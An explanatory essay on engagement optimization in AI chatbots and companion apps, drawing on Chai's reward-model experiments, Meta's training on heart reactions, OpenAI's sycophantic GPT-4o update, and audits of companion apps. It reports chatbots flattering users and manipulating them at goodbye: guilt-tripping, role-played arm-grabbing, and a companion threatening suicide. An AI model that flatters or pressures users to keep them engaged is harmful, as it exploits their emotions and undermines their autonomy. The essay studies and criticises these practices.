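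Users of two identical apps could appear to become attached at different speeds because different kinds of people sign up. Suppose that 40% of lonely users and 10% of other users become attached within a month. If 60% of one app's users are lonely, 28% of its users will become attached within a month. If only 20% of the other app's users are lonely, 16% will. A company could create this difference without changing the chatbot by advertising to people who have just been through a breakup. Recruiting people who already have a companion could have a similar effect.

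The purpose of the conversations matters too. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* divides Reddit users' accounts of compulsive use into escapist roleplay, companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people pursue one question after another. Use could rise quickly in all three, though only companionship centres on a bond with the chatbot. People can also change purposes. Ben came for Spanish practice, but his attachment might grow faster if he began to discuss his feelings in the third month. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversation increased reliance on a chatbot more than talk about policy did. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), an interview study, found that relationships intensified, settled or wound down as users gave the companion a different role in their lives.

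Developers can also change the pace of attachment unintentionally when they update a chatbot. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model judged likely to come from teenagers. They explain that a chatbot's memory can give users the sense of a shared history, so forgotten details, model changes and outages feel like disruptions to a relationship.

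Suppose Ben's app gains a much better memory in his third month, and Ana joins that same week. If the memory strengthens both their bonds, he will seem to have bonded slowly and she quickly, only because she joined later. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem because they couldn't see whether Character.AI changed its models or policies during their study. Plotting attachment against the calendar date as well as the time since joining could reveal such an update, because new and old users' scores would shift together. The plot would not show whether the developer chose the update because it improved retention.

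## What happened to usage when chatbots were tuned for engagement

A few developers have published what they tuned their chatbots for and how usage changed afterwards. If optimizing for engagement makes people bond with chatbots at a recognisable pace, we should see that pace in these cases.

The earliest detailed account comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company set out to make its chatbots more engaging so that users would stay. The main chatbot was a small model by today's standards, which the team had trained further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made its replies bland.

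### Picking the reply most likely to keep people talking

Chai added a reward model, a second and much smaller language model that took the recent conversation and a possible reply as input and estimated the probability that the reply would engage the user. Chai trained it on labels based on users' behaviour. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing afterwards, while the last reply or two before the user left counted as failures. In another, a reply counted as a failure if the user pressed the button to request a different one. In a third, a reply counted as engaging only if the user kept writing and didn't request a different reply.

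The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the system sent the one that the reward model scored highest. This left the chatbot itself unchanged. If Ana wrote that she couldn't sleep, she would see the draft rated most likely to keep her writing and wouldn't know about the other three. Drafting 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by about another 14% but took four times as much computation.

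Chai tested most versions for about 12 hours, counting how many messages users sent per conversation. Normally, only a version that beat the previous best went on to a 30-day retention test. But in one experiment, the researchers tested all three reward models for 30 days, each with its own group of new users, alongside the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
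|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margin of error on the retention figures is about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two could be chance. But the reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. A company that relied only on the 12-hour test would probably still have chosen that model.

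The second row also suggests that part of the gain may have come from the chatbot annoying people less often, since avoiding replies that users reject is close to quality control. Engagement optimization can therefore raise retention without making users more attached.

### Tuned chatbots lost users more slowly

The advantage in retention grew throughout the 30 days. Irvine and colleagues suggest that retention decays exponentially, meaning that the same fraction of the remaining users leaves each day, and that the reward model lowers that fraction. If so, a tuned chatbot that keeps about 0.9% more of its users from one day to the next would have less than 3% higher retention by day 3 and 30% higher retention after 30 days.

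Their own measurements fit a different curve better. The percentage gain rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of days, which is roughly what a power law would produce. Under a power law, many users leave in the first few days, and the rest leave at an ever slower rate. If the two versions were level on day 1, the tuned one would be about 9% ahead on day 3.

| Day | Gain in retention if decay is exponential | Gain if it follows a power law |
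|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 8.9% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 16.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 23.5% |
| 30 | 30.3% | 30.3% |

Either way, the effect of tuning looks like users leaving more slowly, and much of it appears only after the first week. Under the power law, though, some of it is visible earlier. If half of new users return to the untuned app on day 1 and 10% do on day 30, then about 29.7% would use the untuned version on day 3, compared with 32.4% for the tuned one. A company with 10,000 randomly assigned users in each group would easily detect that gap. Someone comparing two different apps could not attribute it to tuning, because the apps might have attracted different users.

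A single user's behavior is even weaker evidence. Suppose we know that Ben's app is one of these two versions and think them equally likely. The probability that he has the tuned version rises from 50% to 52% if he is still using it on day 3, and to 57% if he is still using it on day 30. These figures are based on his use of the app, not his attachment to it.

### Separating a good start from a slow decline

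Chai's researchers later adopted the power law explicitly. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, model the share of users active on day k as:

R(k) = R(1) × k^β

R(1) is the share of users who return on the first day, and β is a negative number that sets how quickly that share then falls, with values closer to zero meaning a slower decline. To compare two versions, the researchers divide one retention rate by the other and plot the logarithm of the result against the logarithm of the day. The points should fall near a straight line. The line's starting height gives one version's initial advantage, and its slope gives the difference in how fast the two versions lose users.

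A chatbot can start with lower retention than another but lose users more slowly. Vicuna, one of the models that Lu and colleagues tested, started below the baseline but had the slowest decline of any system in the comparison. A hypothetical version that started 10% behind the baseline but declined as slowly as Chai's best tuned chatbot would overtake the baseline on day 4 and be about 17% ahead by day 30. A developer who ended the test on day 3 would discard a version they would have kept after a month of testing.

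The system Lu and colleagues were promoting had both advantages. It combined three modest models and picked one at random to write each reply. The researchers attribute its success to the models' different strengths. Research on reinforcement suggests another possible explanation, that less predictable replies kept people writing, but the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish the two.

### Training on hearts

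Meta went further than Chai's early system by retraining the chatbot itself. Meta AI users can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply, though they do this for only about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive a heart. They then trained the chatbot to score well on those predictions and on helpfulness and safety.

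They chose hearts partly because hearts were associated with retention. New users who hearted a 10-percentage-point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, after adjusting for factors such as how many prompts they sent. This doesn't show that more lovable replies make people return, since someone who enjoys chatbots might both give hearts freely and come back.

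In an A/B test, the baseline received about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies. A version that gave the heart predictions a small weight received about 110 (9.7% more), and one that gave them three times that weight received about 128 (28% more). The replies became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The training also made the chatbot say goodbye more often, which few critics of engagement optimization would predict. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so the reward model had learned to score farewells highly. In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Helpfulness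 scores fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, and safety scores fell too.

Someone checking this chatbot for clinginess would have cleared it, even though Meta had trained it on a signal chosen partly for its link to retention. The published results don't show whether retention rose. The aggressive version drew 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, a tiny fraction of 10 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, the extra ones would raise the odds of second-week use by only about 0.02%. The warmer tone could also have raised or lowered retention in other ways.

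Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts. This gives even a company willing to wait for long-term data another reason to train on quick reactions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI both trained ChatGPT on approval and used A/B tests to choose between versions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

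According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then tried the new model on a small number of users and got good results for ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage patterns. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

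In an earlier and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had made the mistake of focusing on short-term feedback without fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change as they continue to use it. An impatient optimizer behaves this way, although neither account describes the ratings as a means of increasing use.

The New York Times found more direct evidence that usage was a criterion. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, they report, the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure of success. Engineers had produced many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful for A/B testing. Four employees said that users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come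 back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going.

Choosing HH partly for its return rate counts as engagement optimization under the definition used so far, even though the company also wanted a more capable model. But the update was available for only a few days, too short a time to observe attachment that takes months to develop. The content of its replies exposed the problem before anyone could measure how quickly people became attached. Users complained right away about absurd praise, and one showed the chatbot saying that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential.

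After removing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who used ChatGPT for many hours a day that spring and summer, and they found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with it. Some people were caught up for a few hours and others for weeks or months. Because the reporters looked for people who had come to harm, their cases can't show how common each duration was, but they do show that people's involvement with the same product varied widely in length.

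### Choosing versions by A/B test

Chai's system generated several candidate replies, scored each by predicting what the user would do, and kept the best. A company that A/B tests versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that brings the most users back applies the same process to whole chatbots, using what users actually did as the score. Repeated selection can therefore work like training on retention.

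Small gains in retention can add up over repeated tests. Suppose a company tests five versions at a time, and their true effects on retention vary at random with a standard deviation of 1%. The best of five will be about 1.2% better than average. If the company could always identify it and built the next five versions from it, retention would be about 26% higher after 20 rounds, nearly as large a gain as Chai achieved with its reward model.

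In practice, selection is weaker than this because tests are noisy, improvements don't always add up, and a company that also cares about accuracy and safety will sometimes reject the version with the highest return rate. Each test also yields very little information because it only picks among a few versions, whereas a reward model can learn from millions of separate replies. Selection can't produce a subtle technique for deepening attachment over months unless some version happens to use it.

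Return rates don't show why people came back. A chatbot version that teaches Spanish better and one that makes users feel guilty for leaving could have the same return rate. And if the company chooses between versions after a week, a feature that increases attachment only in the third month has no advantage.

### OpenAI's stated aims

OpenAI denies that it wants to maximise the time people spend with ChatGPT. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks. But it also says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return rates are a reasonable measure of usefulness if people come back for help, but a worse one if they come back because they have become attached, since the rates don't distinguish between the two.

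The August post also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Safety researchers at OpenAI had suggested such reminders months earlier, after the company's trial with the MIT Media Lab. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the trial was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed.

In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could reach that goal by attracting new users as well as by retaining existing ones, so the goal alone doesn't show that the company tuned the chatbot's behaviour to meet it. OpenAI has also cited record daily and weekly user numbers as evidence of its business growth.

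The company has since made a more formal commitment in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which OpenAI published in March, says the spec commits the company to optimizing replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone still has to decide which extra time is beneficial. OpenAI also notes that the Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product. It therefore doesn't settle how much weight return rates should have when the company chooses between two versions that both comply.

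On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and asking it to consider what the user would want on reflection. A model that met this standard would avoid the main failing of the April 2025 update. However, immediate approval and long-term retention are different targets, and a chatbot could stop flattering people while its developer still selected it for how many users returned after six months.

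### Nobody measured attachment alongside retention

None of these developers published weekly measures of attachment for both a tuned chatbot and an untuned one. Chai randomly assigned people to tuned and untuned versions but recorded only their use and ratings. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment every week but paid people to keep a fixed schedule, so their trial couldn't show who would otherwise have stopped using the chatbot.

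After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT" in 0.15% of users, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. OpenAI had made GPT-5 less validating than its predecessor, but without a matching figure for the older model, the estimate can't show how tuning affected attachment. A single estimate also can't show how fast users became attached.

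Because of the missing data, Chai's curves fit very different accounts of how people bond. Suppose 1,000 people start using each version, and on day 30 the untuned one has 100 users left and the tuned one has 130. The same retention curve could arise in three ways. The additional 30 might have become attached in the first week and stayed for that reason. They might be growing attached gradually, with most of the bond still to come. Or they might feel no attachment and have stayed because the chatbot gave them fewer replies they disliked, which the success of Chai's second reward model makes plausible for at least some of them.

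## Audits of how companion apps are built

Most companion app companies publish far less about how they tune their apps than Chai or Meta has. Researchers can still use the apps as customers and record how the characters behave and what the designers have built around them. These audits can identify features that might speed up a bond, spread it out over time or make it harder to leave, but they don't measure how attached users become.

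### Twelve hundred goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how chatbots reply when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found a farewell such as "gtg" or "ttyl" in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so a developer could often detect that a heavy user was about to leave.

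The researchers then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with each app's chatbot. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they rarely disagreed.

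| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. De Freitas and colleagues had predicted that it would not manipulate users who said goodbye. Its result shows that a companion app can do without manipulative replies, but one app can't show why, because Flourish differs from the others in its purpose, its business model and the kind of character it offers.

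Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that sold premium features, even though its developer has described in detail how it trained chatbots to keep people talking. The rates therefore don't rank the apps by how strongly their developers optimize for engagement.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. In the most common, used in 34% of the replies, the character suggests that the user is leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). In 21%, it implies that leaving would hurt it, and in 20%, it presses the user to answer a question before going. In 16%, it hints at something the user would miss, such as a selfie it has just taken. In 13%, it holds the user back, for instance by grabbing an arm in the role-play, and in 3%, it carries on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combine tactics.

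The two coders agreed with each other, but other people might disagree about which replies are manipulative. For example, a host might say "You're leaving already?" to a guest out of politeness. Even if we exclude every reply that used this tactic, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the first five apps, or about a quarter, still count as manipulative.

The audit also covers only the first few minutes of a relationship. It shows that these replies don't depend on a long history with the user, but not whether they become more or less common after six months. No real user wanted to leave, so the audit can't measure whether the replies persuade people to stay.

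### Messages sent on the way out

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. They then told each person to send a goodbye, and randomly assigned them either a neutral reply or one that used a tactic from the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid for the extra time but didn't mention this beforehand, so the money gave nobody a reason to stay.

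| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Further words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Says there is "one more thing" to tell | 3.60 | 98 | 17.4 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 16.1 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 13.8 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 10.5 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 9.9 |

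All five tactics increased engagement on every measure. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a rise of up to 14 times, from 0.23 messages to 3.60. The "one more thing" reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds. If it worked every night for a year, it would add about eight hours, although people would probably learn to ignore it.

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and pleased they had felt when they read the reply. The researchers used these ratings to estimate which feelings explained the extra engagement. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, perhaps because people sent a quick complaint and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase.

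This analysis is less certain than the finding that the replies increased engagement, because the researchers randomized the replies but not the feelings. People who had stayed to hear more might have concluded afterwards that they had been curious.

De Freitas and colleagues found further support for this when they read 250 conversations in which the participant had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In 75%, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. Everyone who continued after the "one more thing" reply showed curiosity. When the chatbot, Jessie, role-played grabbing participants by the arm, about a third of those who continued objected, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?"

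A developer who counted only messages would record that question as engagement, along with five messages from a user reassuring the chatbot that she had to go to bed. Message counts can therefore rise because people find it harder to leave, even if they don't enjoy the conversation or feel closer to the chatbot.

### No bond needed

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether people were easier to keep from leaving after a longer conversation. They randomly assigned 1,160 US adults to talk to the chatbot for five or 15 minutes and then receive either the neutral goodbye or the manipulative "one more thing" reply. The manipulative reply worked about equally well after either conversation length. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed near 57.

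A jump in use on the first evening therefore need not reflect attachment. Ana might stay up later than she intended because the chatbot hinted at a secret, then delete the app the next day and feel nothing. However, the difference between five and 15 minutes is tiny compared with the months some bonds take to form. The experiment also tested only the tactic that relies on curiosity, which probably depends least on a relationship.

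Some tactics might drive users away later. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 43 after the "one more thing" reply and 48 after the suggestion that the user was leaving too soon. It was 60 when the character demanded an answer, 70 when it pleaded and 74 when it grabbed the user.

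These ratings reflect people's intentions about an app none of them had used, but they suggest how optimizing for short-term engagement might differ from optimizing for long-term retention. A developer who judged replies by how many messages followed in the same session would rank grabbing the user's arm second, but one who judged them by how many users remained a month later might reject it. The "one more thing" reply could do well on both measures, so it is the tactic most likely to remain in an optimized app.

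### Caring for the chatbot

In later work, De Freitas proposed another reason why users might find it hard to leave. Besides the attachment system, which leads people to seek comfort, psychologists describe a caregiving system, which leads them to comfort others in distress. A chatbot that says it will be lonely appeals to the caregiving system. If Ana is already attached, leaving means giving up a source of comfort and also abandoning someone who seems to need her. De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture".

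The Jessie experiment offers little support for the idea so far. Pleading, the clearest appeal to the user's care, had the smallest effect of the five tactics, and guilt explained none of the extra engagement. But participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues had doubted beforehand that people would feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they had just met.

De Freitas predicts that caregiving appeals, in which a chatbot acts distressed when a user leaves, will work better on people who are more attached. Researchers could test this by strengthening some participants' attachment, for instance through repeated conversations or mutual self-disclosure, before the chatbot makes such an appeal. If the prediction is right, pleading would do little in a user's first week and much more in the third month, while hinting at a secret might work from the start. Use could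 then grow gradually even if the chatbot always responded to goodbyes in the same way.

De Freitas also predicts that feeling responsible for an AI, in addition to being comforted by it, will help explain why some users withdraw from other people. On this account, Ana would see less of her friends partly because she was caring for the chatbot instead. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction yet.

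Interviews with people in longer relationships fit the theory better. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people about romances with AI companions, most of which had lasted at least three months. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. When a man mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it.

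Another woman had decided to delete her companion once her exam was over, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. In the most extreme case, a companion threatened to kill itself when the user tried to break up with it.

These accounts show that people sometimes comfort a chatbot that claims to be distressed. They can't show how common this is, because the sample was small and participants chose which excerpts to share. Without a comparison group, they also can't show whether these claims kept people in relationships they would otherwise have ended.

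### Five apps, screen by screen

Rauh and colleagues examined the whole app, not just the conversation. From a list of more than 130 companion apps, they chose the five most widely used that focus on relationships and let users customise the character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, a researcher followed a script on each app, using a factory-reset phone.

The script had three stages. In the first, the researcher created an account and a character. In the second, they tried all the free features. In the third, they bought a subscription, used what it unlocked and went through the steps to cancel. The team also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. Two people independently annotated the recordings of the second and third stages, then compared their notes.

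| App | Missing or misleading information | Skewed or restricted choices | Other dark patterns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

Many of these dark patterns concern money and have little to do with attachment. A typical example is a large subscribe button beside a tiny "X" for declining. Others are claims that a character has "infinite" memory, or features that look free until the user tries them. The totals are also too similar to rank the apps, since an app with more screens gives annotators more to record.

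The annotators disagreed about 23 of the 276 cases, often over whether an ordinary sales technique was bad enough to count as a dark pattern. They disagreed, for example, about locking features until the user reached a certain level. They also disagreed about a character that turned an innocent conversation sensual. One view was that the character was pushing the relationship forward to keep the user engaged, and the other was that this was acceptable if the user had set the character to be flirtatious.

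Some features were plainly there to bring people back. Linky and Paradot gave users virtual currency for turning on notifications, and Linky sent dozens a day. Linky also gave its daily reward on the subscription screen, so anyone collecting it would probably see the prices again. All five apps encouraged regular visits, and those without a daily reward had characters who messaged first or expressed worry when the user stayed away.

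The researcher also told each character that they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Replika's and Linky's characters asked for an explanation. HiWaifu's reply was slightly reproachful but ended with the character walking away, and Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression. Since the test used one message per app, it shows what users may encounter but not how often.

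Rauh and colleagues searched nearly 14,000 Google Play reviews for those that best matched each behaviour they had recorded. More of these best-matching reviews praised the characters' human-like qualities than complained about them. Users may therefore want a feature that strengthens attachment, even if it also makes the app harder to leave.

### Levels, streaks and Ani's affection score

The relationship levels in Replika, Linky and Paradot resemble the reward schedules used in laboratory experiments because they give users a visible goal and a reason to return. In Paradot, for example, users move up levels by earning "relationship points".

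Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has companions with a similar system. The most popular is Ani, a flirtatious anime-style character. The best available evidence is *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. The nonprofit's staff tested Grok from November 2025 to January 2026 with accounts for users aged 13 to 17.

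Testers found that keeping up a "streak", usually an unbroken run of daily use, unlocked clothing for the companions. Talking to a companion for longer, or doing things it "likes", raised the level of the relationship. The companions also sent notifications inviting users to resume conversations, including sexual ones. When one tester suggested talking "all night", the companion agreed immediately.

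More precise descriptions of Ani's scoring come from weaker sources. The *Complete Guide to Ani* from CyberLink, a software vendor, describes an affection score from −10 to +15, divided into five levels. Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, an unofficial guide, reports that users can unlock a lingerie outfit at level 5. Common Sense Media gives no numbers, and xAI does not appear to have confirmed any. The range of the score is therefore not well supported, although the levels and streaks are.

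404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had revealed the instructions for several characters, including Ani. A text reposted online as *xAI Ani System Prompt* contains no rules for awarding affection. If the app keeps an affection score, it must do so in another part of the software or under a different version of the instructions.

The reposted text tells the model playing Ani to chat as if she and the user had just met, but also to be the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE" girlfriend in a codependent relationship. xAI has not confirmed that the copy is accurate. If it is, Ani was instructed to be in love with every user from the first message, in an app that also made users work up through levels of affection.

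### Instant closeness and rationed intimacy

In Replika, Linky and Paradot, too, characters profess closeness immediately, but users must earn intimacy over time. Designers can directly set how fast users earn it. Suppose an app gives Ana 100 points for each day she uses it. She needs 100 points to reach level 2, and each further level takes 50% more points than the one before. Whatever she feels about the character, she will reach level 5 after about eight days and level 10 after about 75, or about 37 if the developer doubles the daily points.

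The rise in Ana's level over two and a half months reflects the developer's points table, so it doesn't show that the relationship deepened at that pace. The character's messages would suggest that the relationship became intimate on the first evening. Ana's own attachment could follow either pattern or neither, and none of the audits measured it.

Designers can change the professions of love and the rewards separately, so an app like this can't be classified as simply fast or slow. If Ben becomes attached in his third month, the reward levels may have drawn him in gradually, or he may have ignored them and come to enjoy the conversations.

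All five apps in the walk-through produced early professions of closeness, so these messages can't distinguish between them either. To find out whether such messages are more common in apps optimized for engagement, researchers would need to compare those apps with ones that aren't. Rauh and colleagues didn't include an app like Flourish, whose developer might have had different incentives.

There is less direct evidence about what months of use would unlock. Rauh and colleagues could see that the apps rationed intimacy, but their walk-throughs were too short to reach the higher levels. A longer audit might find that the rewards continue, or that most users reach the top level within two weeks.

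### Who intended what

A level system is better evidence of deliberate design than a chatbot's pleas for users to stay when they say goodbye. Training a language model could produce the pleas unintentionally, but someone had to decide how users earn points and which outfits each level unlocks. Levels don't prove that the designer was optimizing for engagement, though. Language-learning apps have them too, and a designer might add them because users find them fun.

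A clinging reply could come from written instructions, from training that favoured longer conversations, or from romantic fiction in the model's training data. De Freitas and colleagues leave open which of these explains their results, and whether the apps' designers know how common the replies are.

On some platforms, people outside the company may write the characters. In Chen and Hiniker's study, another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill figure from a book. De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random for PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, so some of the differences between apps could reflect which characters their users like. The company still decides which characters to promote and whether to allow replies like the suicide threat, but that is a different kind of responsibility from writing the characters.

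A general-purpose assistant can also escalate a relationship. One woman in the same study, who used Claude and Gemini, said her romance began when the AI finished an essay by thanking its "human partner". She asked what it had written, and it asked whether she would be willing. Neither is a companion app, so this kind of approach doesn't require levels, streaks or a character designed for romance.

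Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interfaces that exploit people's urge to build and maintain relationships in ways that benefit the product and not the user. In one of their examples, a woman's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and winning him back used up her daily allowance of free messages, after which she had to pay. The example shows how the company could profit from an argument, but not that anyone there had planned for the character to start one.

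Some evidence about Grok comes from inside xAI. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that Musk pressed to make Grok more popular and, in meeting after meeting, championed a new metric called "user active seconds". xAI did not respond when The New York Times asked about the chatbots and their safeguards for *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, though Musk has said the companions will help people strengthen their real-world connections. The metric is much better evidence than anything in Ani's behaviour that xAI wanted people to spend more time with Grok, but it doesn't show that anyone designed her levels for that purpose.

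## Tests that could detect engagement optimization better than pace does

A company that counts "user active seconds", as xAI reportedly did, learns how long people stay but not whether they benefit. Outsiders who track how quickly use grows have the same problem. A better test needs to separate use that benefits people from use that doesn't.

### Three reasons to keep going

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a user to a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

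The model describes people scrolling through posts or videos, but we can apply it to messages with a chatbot. Each person has a deliberate side, which decides whether to open the app and gets value from messages until it has had enough, and an impulsive side, which may keep going anyway. Sessions depend on the average value of a message (v), its cost in time the person could have spent elsewhere (W), and two probabilities. The "span" (q) is the probability, after each message, that the person still has a reason to continue. The "moreishness" (p) is the probability that impulse alone carries them on to the next one. The averages for a session are:

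messages = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the messages the person wanted, and the second covers those that followed on impulse, which took time and brought no benefit. If the net benefit is negative, the deliberate side doesn't open the app.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each message costs Ben 1 unit of time, and that a developer tries three ways of lengthening his sessions.

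| Version | Value per wanted message | Wanted messages | Impulsive messages | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| More to learn | 3 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Same lesson, padded out | 1.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

All three changes raise Ben's messages from 5 to 10. The first doubles his benefit and the other two halve it, but they would all score the same in an A/B test that counted messages.

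If the developer made the app even harder to put down, Ben's benefit would reach zero when his sessions averaged 15 messages, and beyond that point he would stop opening it. The developer would see use rise steadily and then drop to nothing, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

The developer in this model wants to make users happy but mistakes use for benefit, so optimizing for engagement can harm people without bad intent. However, the model leaves out attachment. It treats each session as independent of the last, but someone who has grown attached comes back partly because of earlier sessions.

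Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users directly. Ben sent 10 messages in the version that is harder to put down, but if the developer asked how many he had wanted to send, he would say 5. But he would report no unwanted use of the padded version, because he needed all 10 messages to finish the lesson.

A company could also survey people after each session and check whether longer sessions leave them more satisfied. When impulse is stronger than span, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer. In the version that is harder to put down, though, average benefit peaks at about 25 messages. A small survey would probably miss the decline after that, because it is slow and only about 4% of sessions last long enough to show it.

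### Inferring benefit from later visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose looking at when people come back. They reason that impulse might bring someone back within hours, while real benefit keeps bringing them back for much longer.

They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which every visit temporarily raises the chance of another. Each visit has an impulse effect and a value effect. Both fade exponentially, but the impulse effect fades faster. In their simulations, the fading rates are usually 4 for impulse and 1 for value. If the unit of time is a day, then one day after a visit the impulse effect is at about 2% of its initial strength and the value effect is at 37%. A return several days later therefore suggests that the earlier visit was worthwhile.

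Agarwal and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, return times and a record of what the user saw are enough to estimate both effects. They then recovered the effects from simulated data but did not test the method on real users.

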